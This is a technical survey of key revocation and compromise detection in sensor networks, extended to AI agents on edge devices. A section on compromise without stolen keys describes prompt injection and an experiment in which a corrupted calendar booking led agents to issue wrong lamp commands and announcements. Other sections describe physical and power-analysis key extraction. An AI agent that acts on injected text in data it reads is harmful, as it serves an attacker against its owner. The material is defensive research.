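# Revoking and containing compromised autonomous agents in large networks with little power or bandwidth

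## Sensor nodes, AI agents at the edge, and what revocation has to achieve

A wireless sensor network is a collection of small radio devices that measure conditions such as temperature or movement and send the readings to a collection point. Since about 2002, researchers have studied how such a network can expel a device that an attacker has taken over. Engineers now face a similar problem with AI agents that run on hardware in homes, factories and vehicles. An AI agent is a program in which a language model or similar model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

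A system that warns of forest fires might use 5,000 sensors spread among the trees. Each sensor, called a node, has its own processor, radio and batteries. At the edge of the forest, a better-equipped computer that the owner trusts, called a base station, collects the readings and can send orders back. Few nodes can reach it directly. In *Telos*, Polastre, Szewczyk and Culler tested one widely used node outdoors, four inches above the ground, and found that the signal grew noisier beyond about 60 feet. Most readings therefore pass from neighbour to neighbour over many hops. Nobody visits the nodes once they are in place. This example is invented, but Crossbow, which sold early nodes of this kind, listed networks of more than 1,000 points among their uses.

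An attacker could dig up a node, copy its secret keys and put back a device that runs different software. The neighbouring nodes would accept the device because it holds the right keys. According to *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007), such a node can decrypt messages, inject false data and distort any decision that the nodes make by vote. In the forest, it could report cool air during a fire, or drop the readings of every node whose route to the base station runs through it.

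The remedy is to revoke the node's keys so that the rest of the network no longer accepts them. *On the Distribution and Revocation of Cryptographic Keys in Sensor Networks* (Chan, Gligor and colleagues, 2005) treats expelling a node and revoking its keys as one problem, since a node without valid keys has no effective presence in the network. On the internet, an authority can publish a signed list of certificates it no longer vouches for. Moore and colleagues consider such lists unsuitable for these networks, which often lack a central authority and whose members have little energy, memory or airtime to spare.

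### What a node can afford

Two sensor nodes, the MICA2 and Telos, recur in the older literature. The MICA2 appeared in 2002, and 16 of the 21 papers at the SenSys conference in 2004 used it. Telos followed in 2004, and Crossbow's *TelosB Datasheet* lists an 8 MHz processor for the commercial version. A current chip for the same kind of work runs at 128 MHz, according to Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF54L15* datasheet.

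| | MICA2 (2002) | Telos (2004) | nRF54L15 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory (RAM) | 4 KB | 10 KB | up to 256 KB |
| Program memory | 128 KB | 48 KB | up to 1,524 KB |
| Radio rate | 38.4 kbps | 250 kbps | 250 kbps over IEEE 802.15.4 |
| Radio current while receiving | 9.6 mA | 19.7 mA | 3.4 mA |

The older figures come from Polastre and colleagues, and the 3.4 mA from Nordic Semiconductor's product page. The newer chip has about 25 times the memory of Telos and 16 times the clock speed, but the data rate of IEEE 802.15.4, the short-range radio standard both use, has not changed. Although the newer chip has faster modes, a network built on 802.15.4 gets 250 kbps. Nodes share that rate. When Polastre and colleagues had 30 Telos nodes transmit as quickly as possible, the average reception rate was 150 kbps, or 5 kbps per sender.

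Energy is the tighter limit. In *On the Energy Cost of Communication and Cryptography in Wireless Sensor Networks*, de Meulenaer, Gosset and colleagues measured the power draw of a TelosB in each operating mode and calculated the energy used by single operations. Sending one bit took 0.72 microjoules (µJ), as much as 600 processor cycles, and receiving one took 0.81 µJ. Sending a byte therefore takes about 5.8 µJ, the energy of 4,800 cycles. *The Mote Revolution* (2004), a set of conference slides, gives a much lower figure of 1.5 µJ per byte. The slides assume the nominal 250 kbps, but de Meulenaer and colleagues found that headers, footers and acknowledgements left only 75 kbps for application data on a real TelosB, so 5.8 µJ is the better figure for planning.

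Waiting for a message also uses a lot of energy. A TelosB draws 60 milliwatts while listening, slightly more than while sending, and 35 microwatts while asleep. Polastre and colleagues estimate that a Telos lasts almost three years if it is awake 1% of the time. Their measurements of its current draw imply about eleven days with the radio always on. Nodes therefore sleep and wake briefly to check the channel, and a sender has to repeat its packet until the neighbour wakes. With checks every 100 milliseconds, de Meulenaer and colleagues estimate that this repetition uses 2.57 millijoules (mJ) on average, about as much energy as sending 450 bytes. The energy a revocation protocol uses can therefore depend more on the number of messages than on their length.

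Messages still have hard length limits. An 802.15.4 frame holds 127 bytes, with about 80 left for content when security is on (Hui and Thubert, 2011, *IPv6 Datagrams on IEEE 802.15.4*). For LoRaWAN, a standard for long-range, low-power links, *RP002-1.0.5 LoRaWAN Regional Parameters* (LoRa Alliance, 2025) allows an application 51 bytes per message at the three slowest settings in the European 863–870 MHz band, and at most 242 at faster ones. Its table for the 433 MHz band lists 250 bits per second for the slowest setting and 5,470 for the fastest of the six basic ones. The 2025 edition tripled LoRaWAN's highest data rate (LoRa Alliance, 2025), but a distant node with a weak signal still depends on the slow settings.

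Radio rules reduce this further. CEPT, the body that coordinates European spectrum use, limits devices between 868.0 and 868.6 MHz to transmitting 1% of the time, unless they check for a free channel before transmitting. One per cent of an hour is 36 seconds, which at 250 bits per second allows 1,125 bytes, headers included. The Things Network, a public LoRaWAN network, also has a fair-use policy that limits each node to sending for 30 seconds per day and receiving ten messages per day, including any order to expel a node.

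### The cryptographic tools

Revocation protocols for sensor networks use a small set of tools. The one that uses the least energy is the symmetric key, a secret that two parties share and use both to encrypt and to decrypt. If nodes 17 and 18 hold the same key, anyone without it can't read the messages they encrypt with it. Encrypting a 16-byte block with AES, the standard cipher, takes a TelosB about 9 µJ, less than sending two bytes.

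A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a shared key. When the base station sends node 18 the order "ignore node 17" with a tag, node 18 recomputes the tag and rejects the order if the two differ. Only holders of the key can check the tag, and node 18 cannot use it to prove to node 19 that the order came from the base station, since node 18 could have made the tag itself.

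Public-key signatures do not have this weakness. The base station signs an order with its private key, and all 5,000 nodes can check it with the matching public key but cannot use that key to forge another. With 160-bit elliptic-curve keys, de Meulenaer and colleagues estimate that a TelosB node uses 15 mJ to sign a message and 19 mJ to verify a signature. Verification uses as much energy as sending 3,300 bytes or sleeping for nine minutes. For two nodes to agree on a key, they found that a symmetric protocol with a trusted third party used 12.6 mJ, 99% of it for the radio, while an elliptic-curve protocol used 131 mJ, more than half of it for computation. On this hardware, the common claim that the radio dominates a node's energy use is therefore true for symmetric cryptography but not for public-key methods.

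Sen (2023) reports in *Cryptography and Key Management Schemes for Wireless Sensor Networks* that, for such reasons, most research on these networks concentrates on symmetric keys. Sen also writes that sensor nodes still cannot complete private-key operations. That looks too strong given an estimate of 15 mJ, since a TelosB can sign but signing takes too much energy to do often. Newer chips weaken the objection further, and the nRF54L15 has a dedicated cryptographic engine. But faster arithmetic doesn't shrink the signature. A signature made with a 160-bit key takes 40 bytes, half the usable content of a secured 802.15.4 frame, and the 86-byte certificates in the comparison above do not fit into one frame.

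Much of the work on revocation uses hash functions to provide some of the benefit of signatures. A hash function turns any input into a short value, and nobody can feasibly recover the input from that value. A hash chain applies such a function h repeatedly. The owner picks a random value v₃, computes v₂ = h(v₃), v₁ = h(v₂) and v₀ = h(v₁), and loads v₀ into every node. When a member later shows v₁, anyone can confirm that h(v₁) = v₀, but nobody can work out v₂ from v₁. Moore and colleagues use such chains for tokens that each admit a node for one period.

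A Merkle tree hashes values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root. A node that stores only the root can check any one of m values using log₂ m intermediate hashes, which is ten hashes for 1,024 values. Chan and colleagues describe a scheme in which nodes carry preloaded votes against one another and use a Merkle tree to prove that a vote is genuine. SHA-1, one of the hash functions they recommend, produces 20-byte hashes, so ten hashes take up 200 bytes, or three 802.15.4 frames, not counting the vote itself.

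The last tool, threshold secret sharing, splits a secret into pieces so that any t of them can rebuild it and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. For t = 2, the pieces can be points on a straight line. If the secret is 7, the line could be f(x) = 7 + 3x, with all arithmetic modulo 11. Three nodes receive the points f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, f(0) = 7, while a single point is consistent with every possible secret. If the secret is the value that triggers an expulsion, no node can trigger it alone.

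### Detecting, deciding, punishing

Moore and colleagues separate three stages of revocation: detecting misbehaviour, deciding whether to revoke, and implementing the punishment.

Detection seldom produces proof that everyone has to accept. A node that drops an occasional message may be hostile, or it may have a poor radio link. Moore and colleagues classify evidence by who can be convinced by it. Signed messages can expose a culprit to the whole network, but have the drawbacks already described. A MAC can convince only the neighbour that shares the key. Other evidence can convince only the witness. For example, if a node overhears a neighbour failing to forward a packet, the neighbour can deny it, and a hostile node could make the same accusation falsely.

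Deciding whether to expel an accused node is a separate problem, because if the network expelled every node that a neighbour accused, one compromised node could get all its neighbours expelled by lying. If node A reports to the base station that node B has given inconsistent accounts of its location, and B denies it, the base station can determine only that one of them is misbehaving. Nearby nodes have more evidence, so many proposals let them decide, by voting or by some other rule.

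Punishment usually means that every node deletes the keys it shares with the expelled node, though nodes can instead keep a blacklist or route around it. In each case, a node that misses the order keeps trusting the expelled node. The exposure window is the time between the decision to revoke a node and the last action that anyone accepts from it. Sleeping radios, lost packets and transmission limits lengthen this window.

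Revocation is harder than ordinary network maintenance because the adversary takes part in it. Chan and colleagues note that captured nodes can refuse to carry out protocol steps, exhaust the resources of honest nodes, or collude to expel legitimate members while following the rules exactly. A protocol therefore has to reach every node that still trusts the compromised one, quickly and in few messages, without making it easy for attackers to cause over-revocation, the removal of members that should have stayed. These aims conflict, because waiting for many witnesses instead of acting on a single accusation makes the protocol harder to abuse but leaves the attacker in the network for longer.

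### AI agents on edge devices

An edge deployment puts AI agents on or near the devices they control, away from a data centre. The language model itself may run there too, or the agent may call a model over the internet. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum*, *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (2026)

A mapping study lists systems from 2025 and 2026 for smart homes, mobile networks, factories and vehicles. In homes, the tasks include coordinating devices and troubleshooting. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) considers agents that read logs to find faulty devices and automations.

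*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) details one such system, which runs four agents in a home. A root agent on a Mac mini takes requests in ordinary language and divides up the work. One manager agent, on a small Intel computer, handles lights, switches and media, and another, on a Pixel 4 phone, operates apps that offer no other interface. The fourth agent records what the others do. The agents exchange short messages through a broker on the Mac mini and call hosted models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, to reason. When told "I'm working from home today", the system adjusted the lights and speaker and turned off the television. The median time from request to result was 8 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the models.

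The Mac mini has 16 GB of memory, 1.6 million times as much as a TelosB sensor node, and runs on mains power. Zhan and colleagues report no power draw or link speeds, so energy and bandwidth can't be compared in the same way, but a home that sends every decision to a hosted model needs a working broadband connection, not a 250 kbps radio. Running the model locally takes more memory. Later experiments by the same group used Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model whose 27 billion parameters fill 13.5 GB even at half a byte each. Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF54LM20A* datasheet describes one of the chips between these two extremes, with 512 KB of memory. A variant adds an accelerator for voice control, audio classification and low-fidelity vision, which are useful machine learning tasks but fall far short of running a language model that plans and acts.

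An edge agent's resources are therefore closer to a base station's than to a sensor node's. HearthNet makes the same division. Its lamps, speakers and cameras are simple endpoints, and Zhan and colleagues deliberately avoided giving each device its own agent. An edge agent can verify signatures freely, so the resource savings that sensor researchers worked for matter mainly where agents command, or communicate through, devices with small batteries and slow radios. The scale, however, is smaller than in sensor networks. The HearthNet prototype had four agents and about ten devices, so it provides no evidence about networks with thousands of members.

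### Compromise without stolen keys

Most sensor-network research assumes that an attacker obtains a node's keys. An attacker can influence an AI agent without obtaining its keys. In prompt injection, someone puts text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The agent then acts for the attacker under its own name and with valid credentials.

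*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports a closely related experiment. A tree of language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, setting real lamps and posting announcements. The researchers corrupted one booking at the point where an agent read it, inserting false data rather than a hidden command, but by the same route. The model that read the entry adopted it in every run with this fault, on all six model deployments, including 80 out of 80 runs with Qwen. When the root planner read the bad entry and nothing intervened, the Qwen runs produced 22 wrong lamp commands and 8 wrong announcements after the alert. No downstream agent had to exceed its permissions to produce these errors.

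Each stage of revocation changes as a result. A valid MAC or signature shows which agent sent a command but not whose wishes it serves, so detection has to examine behaviour or the origin of the data. Deciding what to revoke is harder, because a misbehaving agent may be working as designed on a bad record, and expelling the agent leaves that record in place. Deleting the agent's keys stops it, but other agents may already have acted on its output or stored it.

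Restarting the agent with new keys may not help either. HearthNet's agents make a fresh call to the model for each message, based on the current shared record, so a restarted agent behaves like one that never stopped, as Zhan and colleagues note. This is useful after a crash, but if the shared record contains the injected text, the restarted agent will read it again. HearthNet's failure model covers only honest agents that may crash, and leaves compromised agents to other defences.

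## What an attacker gains by capturing one node

How much an attacker learns from a captured node depends on how the owner handed out keys before deployment. If every node holds the same key, one capture exposes all traffic, and the owner cannot shut out the captured node without shutting out the rest. If each key belongs to only two nodes, a capture exposes only that node's own traffic, and the others can expel it by deleting one key each. Separate keys for every pair are better, but early nodes lacked the memory for them, so researchers designed most of the schemes below to get similar protection from less memory.

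### What capture took in published tests

Hartung, Balasalle and Han (2005), in *Node Compromise in Sensor Networks*, copied the contents of a MICA2 node's memories in under a minute. Designers of some early protocols had assumed that extracting keys from a node would take a long time. The researchers used free software, a cable costing a few dollars and a programming board of a type costing tens to hundreds of dollars. They assumed an attacker who knew standard debugging tools but had no laboratory. They read working memory, which loses its contents without power, as easily as the other memories, although designers had considered keys safer there.

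In *Tampering with Motes* (2006), Becher, Benenson and Dornseif evaluated how much effort several physical attacks on sensor nodes take. They concluded, as de Meulenaer and Standaert report in *Stealthy Compromise of Wireless Sensor Nodes with Power Analysis Attacks*, that the attacker has to take the node out of the network for a substantial period. During that time, its neighbours have a chance to notice that it is missing.

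De Meulenaer and Standaert later showed that an attacker can avoid this. They measured the power drawn by a MICAz, a relative of the MICA2, and a TelosB, and recovered encryption keys from both while the nodes stayed in place and kept sending. They needed about 40 encrypted messages from the MICAz and 80 from the TelosB. An attacker could therefore recover the key in about 13 hours from a TelosB that sends a packet every ten minutes, and within minutes from a MICAz that sends every second. The attack required an oscilloscope, careful soldering and undisturbed access to the node. The researchers used their own encryption software, which had no protection against such measurements, so these figures are for unprotected nodes.

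Industrial hardware has had similar weaknesses. In *Reverse engineering WirelessHart hardware*, Lorente carried out low-cost attacks on nodes built for WirelessHART, an industrial automation standard. The nodes' microcontrollers have several safeguards against reading out memory, but the safeguards are off by default.

None of these tests covers a current chip such as the nRF54L15, so the times are a poor guide to what a new device would withstand. They are still a good reason to distrust any protocol that is safe only if attackers are slow.

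### One key for everyone, or one for every pair

The simplest scheme loads the same key into every node. It takes 16 bytes of memory and lets any two nodes communicate immediately. But as Eschenauer and Gligor (2002) point out in *A Key-Management Scheme for Distributed Sensor Networks*, the scheme makes selective revocation impossible. If the owner encrypts a replacement key under the old one and broadcasts it, an attacker who has captured a node can decrypt it too.

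LEAP, a protocol that Sen reviews, also starts from a shared key but limits how long the key exists. Just after deployment, neighbours use it to compute a separate key for each pair, and then every node erases it. This works if no attacker can extract the shared key before then. Hartung and colleagues doubt that this always holds, because nodes scattered from an aircraft might need tens of minutes to find their neighbours, and an attacker needs less than one minute with a node to extract the key.

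At the other extreme, the owner creates a separate key for every pair of nodes. In a network of n nodes, each node stores n − 1 keys, and the network has n(n − 1)/2 in total. For 10,000 nodes, that comes to 9,999 keys per node and about 50 million overall. Capturing a node reveals nothing about links between other nodes. The other nodes can remove a captured node by deleting the keys they share with it.

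Eschenauer and Gligor considered a separate key for every pair of nodes impractical in networks of more than about 10,000 nodes. Even with short 64-bit keys, each node would need 80 KB of memory for keys alone, eight times the working memory of a Telos. With 128-bit keys, the 9,999 keys take 160 KB, but this is about a tenth of the program memory in the largest nRF54L15, so memory alone no longer rules out the scheme for a new network of this size. Two of their other objections still apply. A node talks only to its neighbours, so it never uses most of its keys. Anyone who adds nodes later also has to get new keys to all the existing ones, unless the owner loaded spare keys at the start.

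A base station can avoid the storage problem by issuing keys on request. Each node then stores only the key it shares with the base station, and two nodes that need to communicate request a shared key from it. According to the 2005 review by Chan and colleagues, a captured node again reveals nothing about other links, and the base station can revoke it by sending an authenticated message to each node. But an attacker who takes over the base station gets everything, and the nodes closest to it may run down their batteries relaying requests.

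### Random key rings

In 2002, Eschenauer and Gligor proposed a compromise in which the owner generates a large pool of P keys before deployment and loads each node with a key ring of k keys chosen at random from the pool. After deployment, each node broadcasts the identifiers of its keys, and any two neighbours that share a key use it to encrypt their link.

Two rings don't always overlap. Suppose that node A already has its ring. Node B's ring could be any of the C(P, k) possible selections of k keys from the pool, where C(P, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from P. Of these, C(P − k, k) avoid all of A's keys. The probability that A and B share at least one key is therefore

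1 − C(P − k, k) / C(P, k).

With k = 250 and P = 100,000, the probability that two rings share at least one key is about 0.47, even though each ring holds only 0.25% of the pool. This happens for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday.

Not every pair of neighbours needs a common key, as long as chains of keyed links connect the whole network. Eschenauer and Gligor used a result by Erdős and Rényi on random graphs, in which chance decides whether any two points are linked, to calculate that 10,000 nodes almost certainly form one connected network if each has keyed links to about 20 others. If 40 nodes are within radio range of one another, two neighbours must then share a key with a probability of about 0.5. Eschenauer and Gligor say 250 keys per node are enough for this, but the exact formula requires 263. The difference matters little because a node with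 250 keys still has about 18 keyed links, and the chance that the network is connected falls only from 0.99999 to about 0.9999.

These calculations assume fairly even coverage, but hills, walls or gaps between nodes could split a real network. Chan, Perrig and Song (2003), in *Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks*, suggest that cut-off nodes should raise their transmission power or ask neighbours to forward their messages.

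When two neighbours share no key, one can send the other a new key, called a path key, through nodes that already have keyed links. In Eschenauer and Gligor's simulations of 1,000 nodes, each with a ring of 75 keys from a pool of 10,000, a node could reach half its neighbours directly and most of the others within three links. Each node along the way decrypts the path key and encrypts it again, so an attacker who controls one of them can read it.

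A ring of 250 keys takes 4 KB, a fortieth of what a node would need to store a separate key for every other node. It is less secure, though, because many nodes hold the same key. In a network of 10,000 nodes, each key in the pool is on about 25 rings. An attacker who captures one node gets 250 of the 100,000 keys and can read 0.25% of the links between other nodes, wherever they are in the network. That is about 230 links, compared with the captured node's own 18 or so.

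More captures add to the damage. One random ring misses a given key with probability 1 − k/P, so x random rings all miss it with probability (1 − k/P)^x. After x captures, the probability that the attacker can read a given link is

1 − (1 − k/P)^x.

For k = 250, P = 100,000 and x = 50, this is 11.8%. An attacker who captures 0.5% of the nodes can read more than a tenth of the remaining traffic.

The formula assumes that the attacker captures nodes at random. Since nodes announce their key identifiers openly, Chan and colleagues warn that an eavesdropper could pick the nodes whose rings overlap least. For 50 captures the gain is small, because even 50 rings with no key in common would expose only 12.5% of links. The announcements are more useful to an attacker who wants to read one particular link. That attacker can look up the about 23 other nodes that hold its key and capture whichever is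 easiest to reach.

Revoking a captured node also disrupts honest nodes. A controller that knows which keys each node holds broadcasts a signed list of the captured node's 250 key identifiers, and every node deletes any of those keys it holds. Neither the captured node nor any copies the attacker has made of it can then use its key ring. But about 230 links between honest nodes also lose their keys, and those nodes must find another common key or set up a path key. After 50 such revocations, the probability that two neighbours share a usable key falls from 0.47 to about 0.42. Eschenauer and Gligor recommend allowing for this when choosing the ring size. Deleting the keys protects future messages on the exposed links, but the attacker can still decrypt any messages recorded earlier.

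Random key rings suit small networks better than large ones, because the share of links exposed depends on the number of captures and not on the size of the network. Chan and colleagues propose limiting the network's size so that, until the attacker can read some fraction f of all links, the captures expose fewer links elsewhere than the captured nodes had themselves. If it takes x captures to reach f, the network can have at most 2x(1 + 1/f) nodes. With f = 10%, a ring of 250 keys and a pool of 100,000, x is 42 and the limit is about 930 nodes. Eschenauer and Gligor chose those ring and pool sizes for a network of 10,000. The 10% is a judgement, and an owner who cares less about secrecy could accept a higher fraction. But a network that stays connected at 10,000 nodes can still be much too large to withstand a few dozen captures.

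### Requiring several shared keys

Chan and colleagues changed the scheme into one they call q-composite, in which two neighbours need at least q keys in common and hash all the keys they share to form the key for their link. An attacker then needs every one of those shared keys to read the link.

If neighbours must share q keys to connect, instead of just one, their rings must overlap more. The pool therefore has to be smaller, and each captured ring covers more of it. With rings of 200 keys and a probability of 0.33 that two neighbours can connect, the pool has about 100,000 keys if one shared key is enough, but only about 34,000 if q = 2. After 50 captures, the attacker can read 9.52% of other links in the original one-key scheme and 4.74% with q = 2. The advantage disappears at around 130 captures, when both versions expose between a fifth and a quarter of other links, and beyond that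 q = 2 exposes more than the original scheme.

Chan and colleagues think this is a good trade, because small attacks are easier to carry out and harder to notice. One silent node might have a flat battery or a blocked signal, but dozens of silent nodes would look suspicious. Later work by de Meulenaer and Standaert weakens this argument, since a node that stays in place and keeps sending raises no suspicion, however many others have been attacked in the same way. Still, an attacker would need hours at each node that transmits rarely. Revocation works as it does for ordinary key rings, and honest nodes lose keys in the same way.

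Chan and colleagues also propose strengthening links after the nodes have set them up. Node A sends several random values to node B, each through a different common neighbour, and both combine the values with their existing key. To learn the new key, the attacker must know the old one and intercept every value. If the attacker can read any one link with probability b, and k common neighbours each relay a value, the probability of breaking the strengthened link is b(2b − b²)^k. For b = 0.1 and three neighbours, it falls from one in 10 to about one in 1,458. In a simulation of 10,000 nodes with b = 0.2, the share of links that the attacker could read fell from 20% to 2.2%. Chan and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten times the radio traffic of ordinary key set-up. Nodes do this only once, but it uses a significant amount of battery power.

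### Random pairwise keys

The third scheme by Chan and colleagues again uses keys that only two nodes hold. They observed that if a network of n nodes stays connected when two neighbours share a key with probability p, each node needs keys for only about np randomly chosen nodes instead of all n − 1 others. Each node stores every key with the identity of the other node that holds it.

A captured node therefore reveals nothing about links between other nodes. A node can also identify exactly which neighbour it is talking to, because only those two nodes hold the key they share. With random key rings, a node can check only that its neighbour holds a certain key, which some 25 nodes may have. Identification matters for revocation because a node that detects a neighbour misbehaving has to know which node to accuse. To expel a node, each node that shares a key with it deletes that key, and no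 other link is affected. The same nodes can hold the preloaded votes mentioned earlier, which would let them expel it without a base station.

The drawback is memory. For 10,000 nodes and p = 0.47, each node needs about 4,700 keys, or 75 KB. That is less than half of what separate keys for every pair would take, but 19 times as much as a key ring. At the same p, a node with room for 250 keys can belong to a network of only about 530 nodes.

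Chan and colleagues extend the scheme by having neighbours pass on a node's identity over two further hops. Nine times as many nodes then receive it, and the node can set up keys with those beyond its own radio range. The network can be nine times as large for the same memory, or each of the 10,000 nodes can manage with about 520 keys. But nodes forward these announcements without checking them, so an attacker can send out invented identities and the network will spread them. Where that is a serious risk, Chan and colleagues advise limiting the number of hops or leaving the extension out.

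### Schemes that fail at a threshold

Blom, and later Blundo and colleagues, designed key schemes for conventional networks that researchers then adapted for sensors. Each pair of nodes has its own key, which the nodes compute instead of storing. Chan and colleagues explain in their review that an attacker who captures up to λ nodes learns nothing about the keys between the others. Capturing one more node than λ lets the attacker compute every key in the network.

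The version by Blundo and colleagues uses a polynomial f(x, y) that gives the same result when x and y are swapped. The owner keeps the polynomial secret and gives node i only f(i, y). Take f(x, y) = 3 + 2(x + y) + 5xy, with all arithmetic modulo 11. Node 1 receives f(1, y) = 5 + 7y, and node 2 receives f(2, y) = 7 + y. To talk to node 2, node 1 sets y = 2 and gets 19, which is 8 modulo 11. Node 2 sets y = 1 and also gets 8, so both have the same key without exchanging any secret.

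In this example λ = 1. An attacker who captures node 1 learns two equations in the three secret coefficients 3, 2 and 5, and every possible value of the key shared by nodes 2 and 3 remains equally likely. An attacker who also captures node 2 has enough equations to find all three coefficients and compute every key.

In a real network λ would be much larger. The memory for 250 keys can hold the 250 coefficients for λ = 249. Up to 249 captures then expose no other links, compared with 46% for random key rings, but the 250th exposes every link. Computing a key also takes about 249 multiplications, and Chan and colleagues recommend only low-degree polynomials for sensor nodes.

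The other nodes can easily expel a captured node by refusing to compute a key for its number, but the attacker keeps what it has learned. A network that has expelled 200 captured nodes is still only 50 captures from complete failure, and the count of captures returns to zero only if the owner distributes a new polynomial. Revocation therefore restores less security here than with random key rings, where deleting a captured ring takes its keys out of use.

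Du and colleagues, and separately Liu and Ning, later combined these ideas by replacing the single keys in the random pool with instances of Blom's or Blundo's scheme. A few captures then reveal much less than with ordinary key rings, but security still collapses at a threshold. Other researchers assigned keys by a fixed rule instead of at random. In a design by Camtepe and Yener that Sen describes, any two rings share exactly one key. With rings of 252 keys it supports 63,253 nodes, but each key is on 252 rings, and one capture exposes about 0.4% of links. PIKE, by Chan and Perrig, arranges the nodes in a virtual grid and gives each node a separate key for every other node in its row and column, or 198 keys per node in a network of 10,000. Two nodes in different rows and columns set up a key through a third node that shares a row with one and a column with the other. This takes more messages,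 and an attacker who has captured the third node can read the key.

The table compares the main schemes for 10,000 nodes with 16-byte keys. For schemes in which only some neighbours can connect directly, it uses an assumed connection probability of 0.47.

| Scheme | Stored per node | Other links exposed by 1 capture | By 50 captures | Removing a node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network-wide key | 1 key (16 bytes) | All | All | Impossible |
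| A key for every pair | 9,999 keys (160 KB) | None | None | Every node deletes one key |
| Random key rings | 250 keys (4 KB) | 0.25% | 11.8% | Every node deletes the captured ring's keys, including those honest nodes use |
| q-composite, q = 2 | 250 keys (4 KB) | 0.002% | 4.7% | Every node deletes the captured ring's keys, including those honest nodes use |
| Random pairwise keys | About 4,700 keys (75 KB) | None | None | About 4,700 nodes delete one key each |
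| Blom or Blundo, λ = 249 | 250 values (4 KB) | None | None, but all after 250 | Every node refuses its number, but the attacker keeps its coefficients |

### A seized device that runs an AI agent

An edge device running an AI agent can hold credentials, model weights, and the agent's instructions and stored memory. Revocation helps with the credentials but not with the rest.

An agent uses credentials to log in to other services. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, lists the credentials that coding agents typically inherit from a developer's computer, including SSH keys, access tokens for code repositories and cloud accounts. Anyone who obtains them can use most of them from any machine. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. These numbers come from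 software development, but a household or factory agent that calls a hosted model also needs a credential. If the owner copies one access key to every device, it creates the same problem as a network-wide key. A thief who seizes one device can act as any of them, and cancelling the key cuts them all off.

Whether a thief also gets model weights depends on where the model runs. HearthNet, the household system described earlier, calls hosted models, so its Mac mini gives access to the accounts but contains no weights. A device that runs an open model such as Qwen 3.8 27B holds weights that anyone can download. The loss is greater if the owner has trained the model further on private data. Revocation cannot disable a stolen copy, because the thief can run it without anyone else's cooperation. Nor can it recover stolen instructions and stored memory, which may include calendars, household routines,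 or the names of other agents and what they will do on request. The owner can change any passwords mentioned there, but the thief will still have the other information.

Hardware key storage limits what an attacker gains. A secure chip, or a protected part of the main processor, generates a private key and signs with it but never releases it. In Ganesan's design, each agent has a separate key for every service, and a person signs a statement of what the agent may do with each key and until when. A thief cannot copy the keys to another machine, and a service can cancel one agent's key without affecting any other. Pairwise keys have the same advantages in a sensor network, but separate keys add almost no overhead here because an agent needs them for a handful of services rather than 10,000 neighbours.

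But the thief still has the device, and the chip will sign for software on it. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights can get around the software check meant to prevent misuse. Such an attacker could keep using the agent's authority until someone revokes the key or the permission expires, but could not take actions that need approval on the owner's phone. Ganesan's analysis also excludes physical attacks on the secure hardware. De Meulenaer and Standaert measured power on ordinary microcontrollers, so their results don't show that a secure chip would fail too, but an owner whose devices can be stolen has to consider such attacks. The design is so far an informal proposal, and Ganesan has not built a full version.

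Protecting an agent's weights and memory takes more than storing its keys securely. Ganesan distinguishes four levels of assurance, from keys held in ordinary software to hardware that isolates both the keys and the agent's code and checks which software is running. Only the highest level shields the running agent from the rest of the machine, and Ganesan expects it mainly in cloud data centres. A developer's computer typically reaches the level below, where secure hardware holds the keys but the agent runs outside it. Edge devices with the same kind of chip would also protect the keys but not the running agent.

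Key storage also does not help against false inputs, which can mislead a sensor node as well as an AI agent. Eschenauer and Gligor noted in 2002 that a node with manipulated inputs may keep communicating normally. They thought the way to catch it was to compare its readings with those of other sensors covering the same area, which requires enough nodes for their coverage to overlap.

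## Detecting a compromised node or agent on a small energy budget

A network can expel a compromised node only after another member detects a problem. Radio helps because each transmission reaches every node in range. A neighbour can record when, how often and how strongly a node transmits, and can read the content if it holds the key. It cannot observe what the node actually measured, and it needs a separate protocol to check which software the node runs. A captured node that forwards every packet and reports plausible readings therefore looks the same as an honest one.

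### What it costs to listen

At the rates de Meulenaer and colleagues measured, a TelosB uses about 0.8 mJ to overhear a full 127-byte frame, slightly more than it uses to transmit one. Waiting for the frame takes far more energy. If a neighbour takes a tenth of a second to forward a packet, a node that stays awake to check uses 6 mJ, eight times the energy of transmitting the packet.

A sensor that sends one packet every ten minutes would use less than 1 J a day watching what happens to its 144 packets. This is small compared with the 55 J or so that a TelosB uses each day if it is awake 1% of the time. But a node close to the base station might pass on 10,000 packets a day, and watching what happens to each of them would take 60 J. A node that listened all the time to check its neighbours' other traffic too would empty its batteries in days.

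Some devices can't easily monitor other devices' traffic. Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering IoT Security*, built a detector for the ESP32, a common Wi-Fi microcontroller. They considered having it pick up all traffic in range, but the chip could not keep a stable connection to its own network in that mode. Their detector therefore examines only the traffic the device itself sends and receives.

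### The watchdog

In 2000, Marti, Giuli and colleagues, in *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, proposed a program called a watchdog, which checks whether the next node on a route passes packets on. Suppose that a packet travels from S to D through A, B and C. Node A cannot reach C, but it can hear B. The watchdog on A then works in four steps:

1. A keeps a copy of the packet and sends the original to B.
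2. A listens for B's transmission to C and compares it with the copy.
3. If they match, A deletes the copy. If A hears no match within a time limit, it adds one to B's failure count.
4. When the count passes a threshold, A reports B to S, which then looks for a route that avoids B.

To check that B forwards a packet correctly, A has to know where B should send it. Otherwise, B could address it to a node that does not exist without A noticing, so Marti and colleagues used source routing, in which each packet lists its whole route. A can also detect that B has altered a packet, but only if the nodes don't encrypt each link separately. Pairwise keys therefore make a captured node harder to monitor, although they make it easy to expel.

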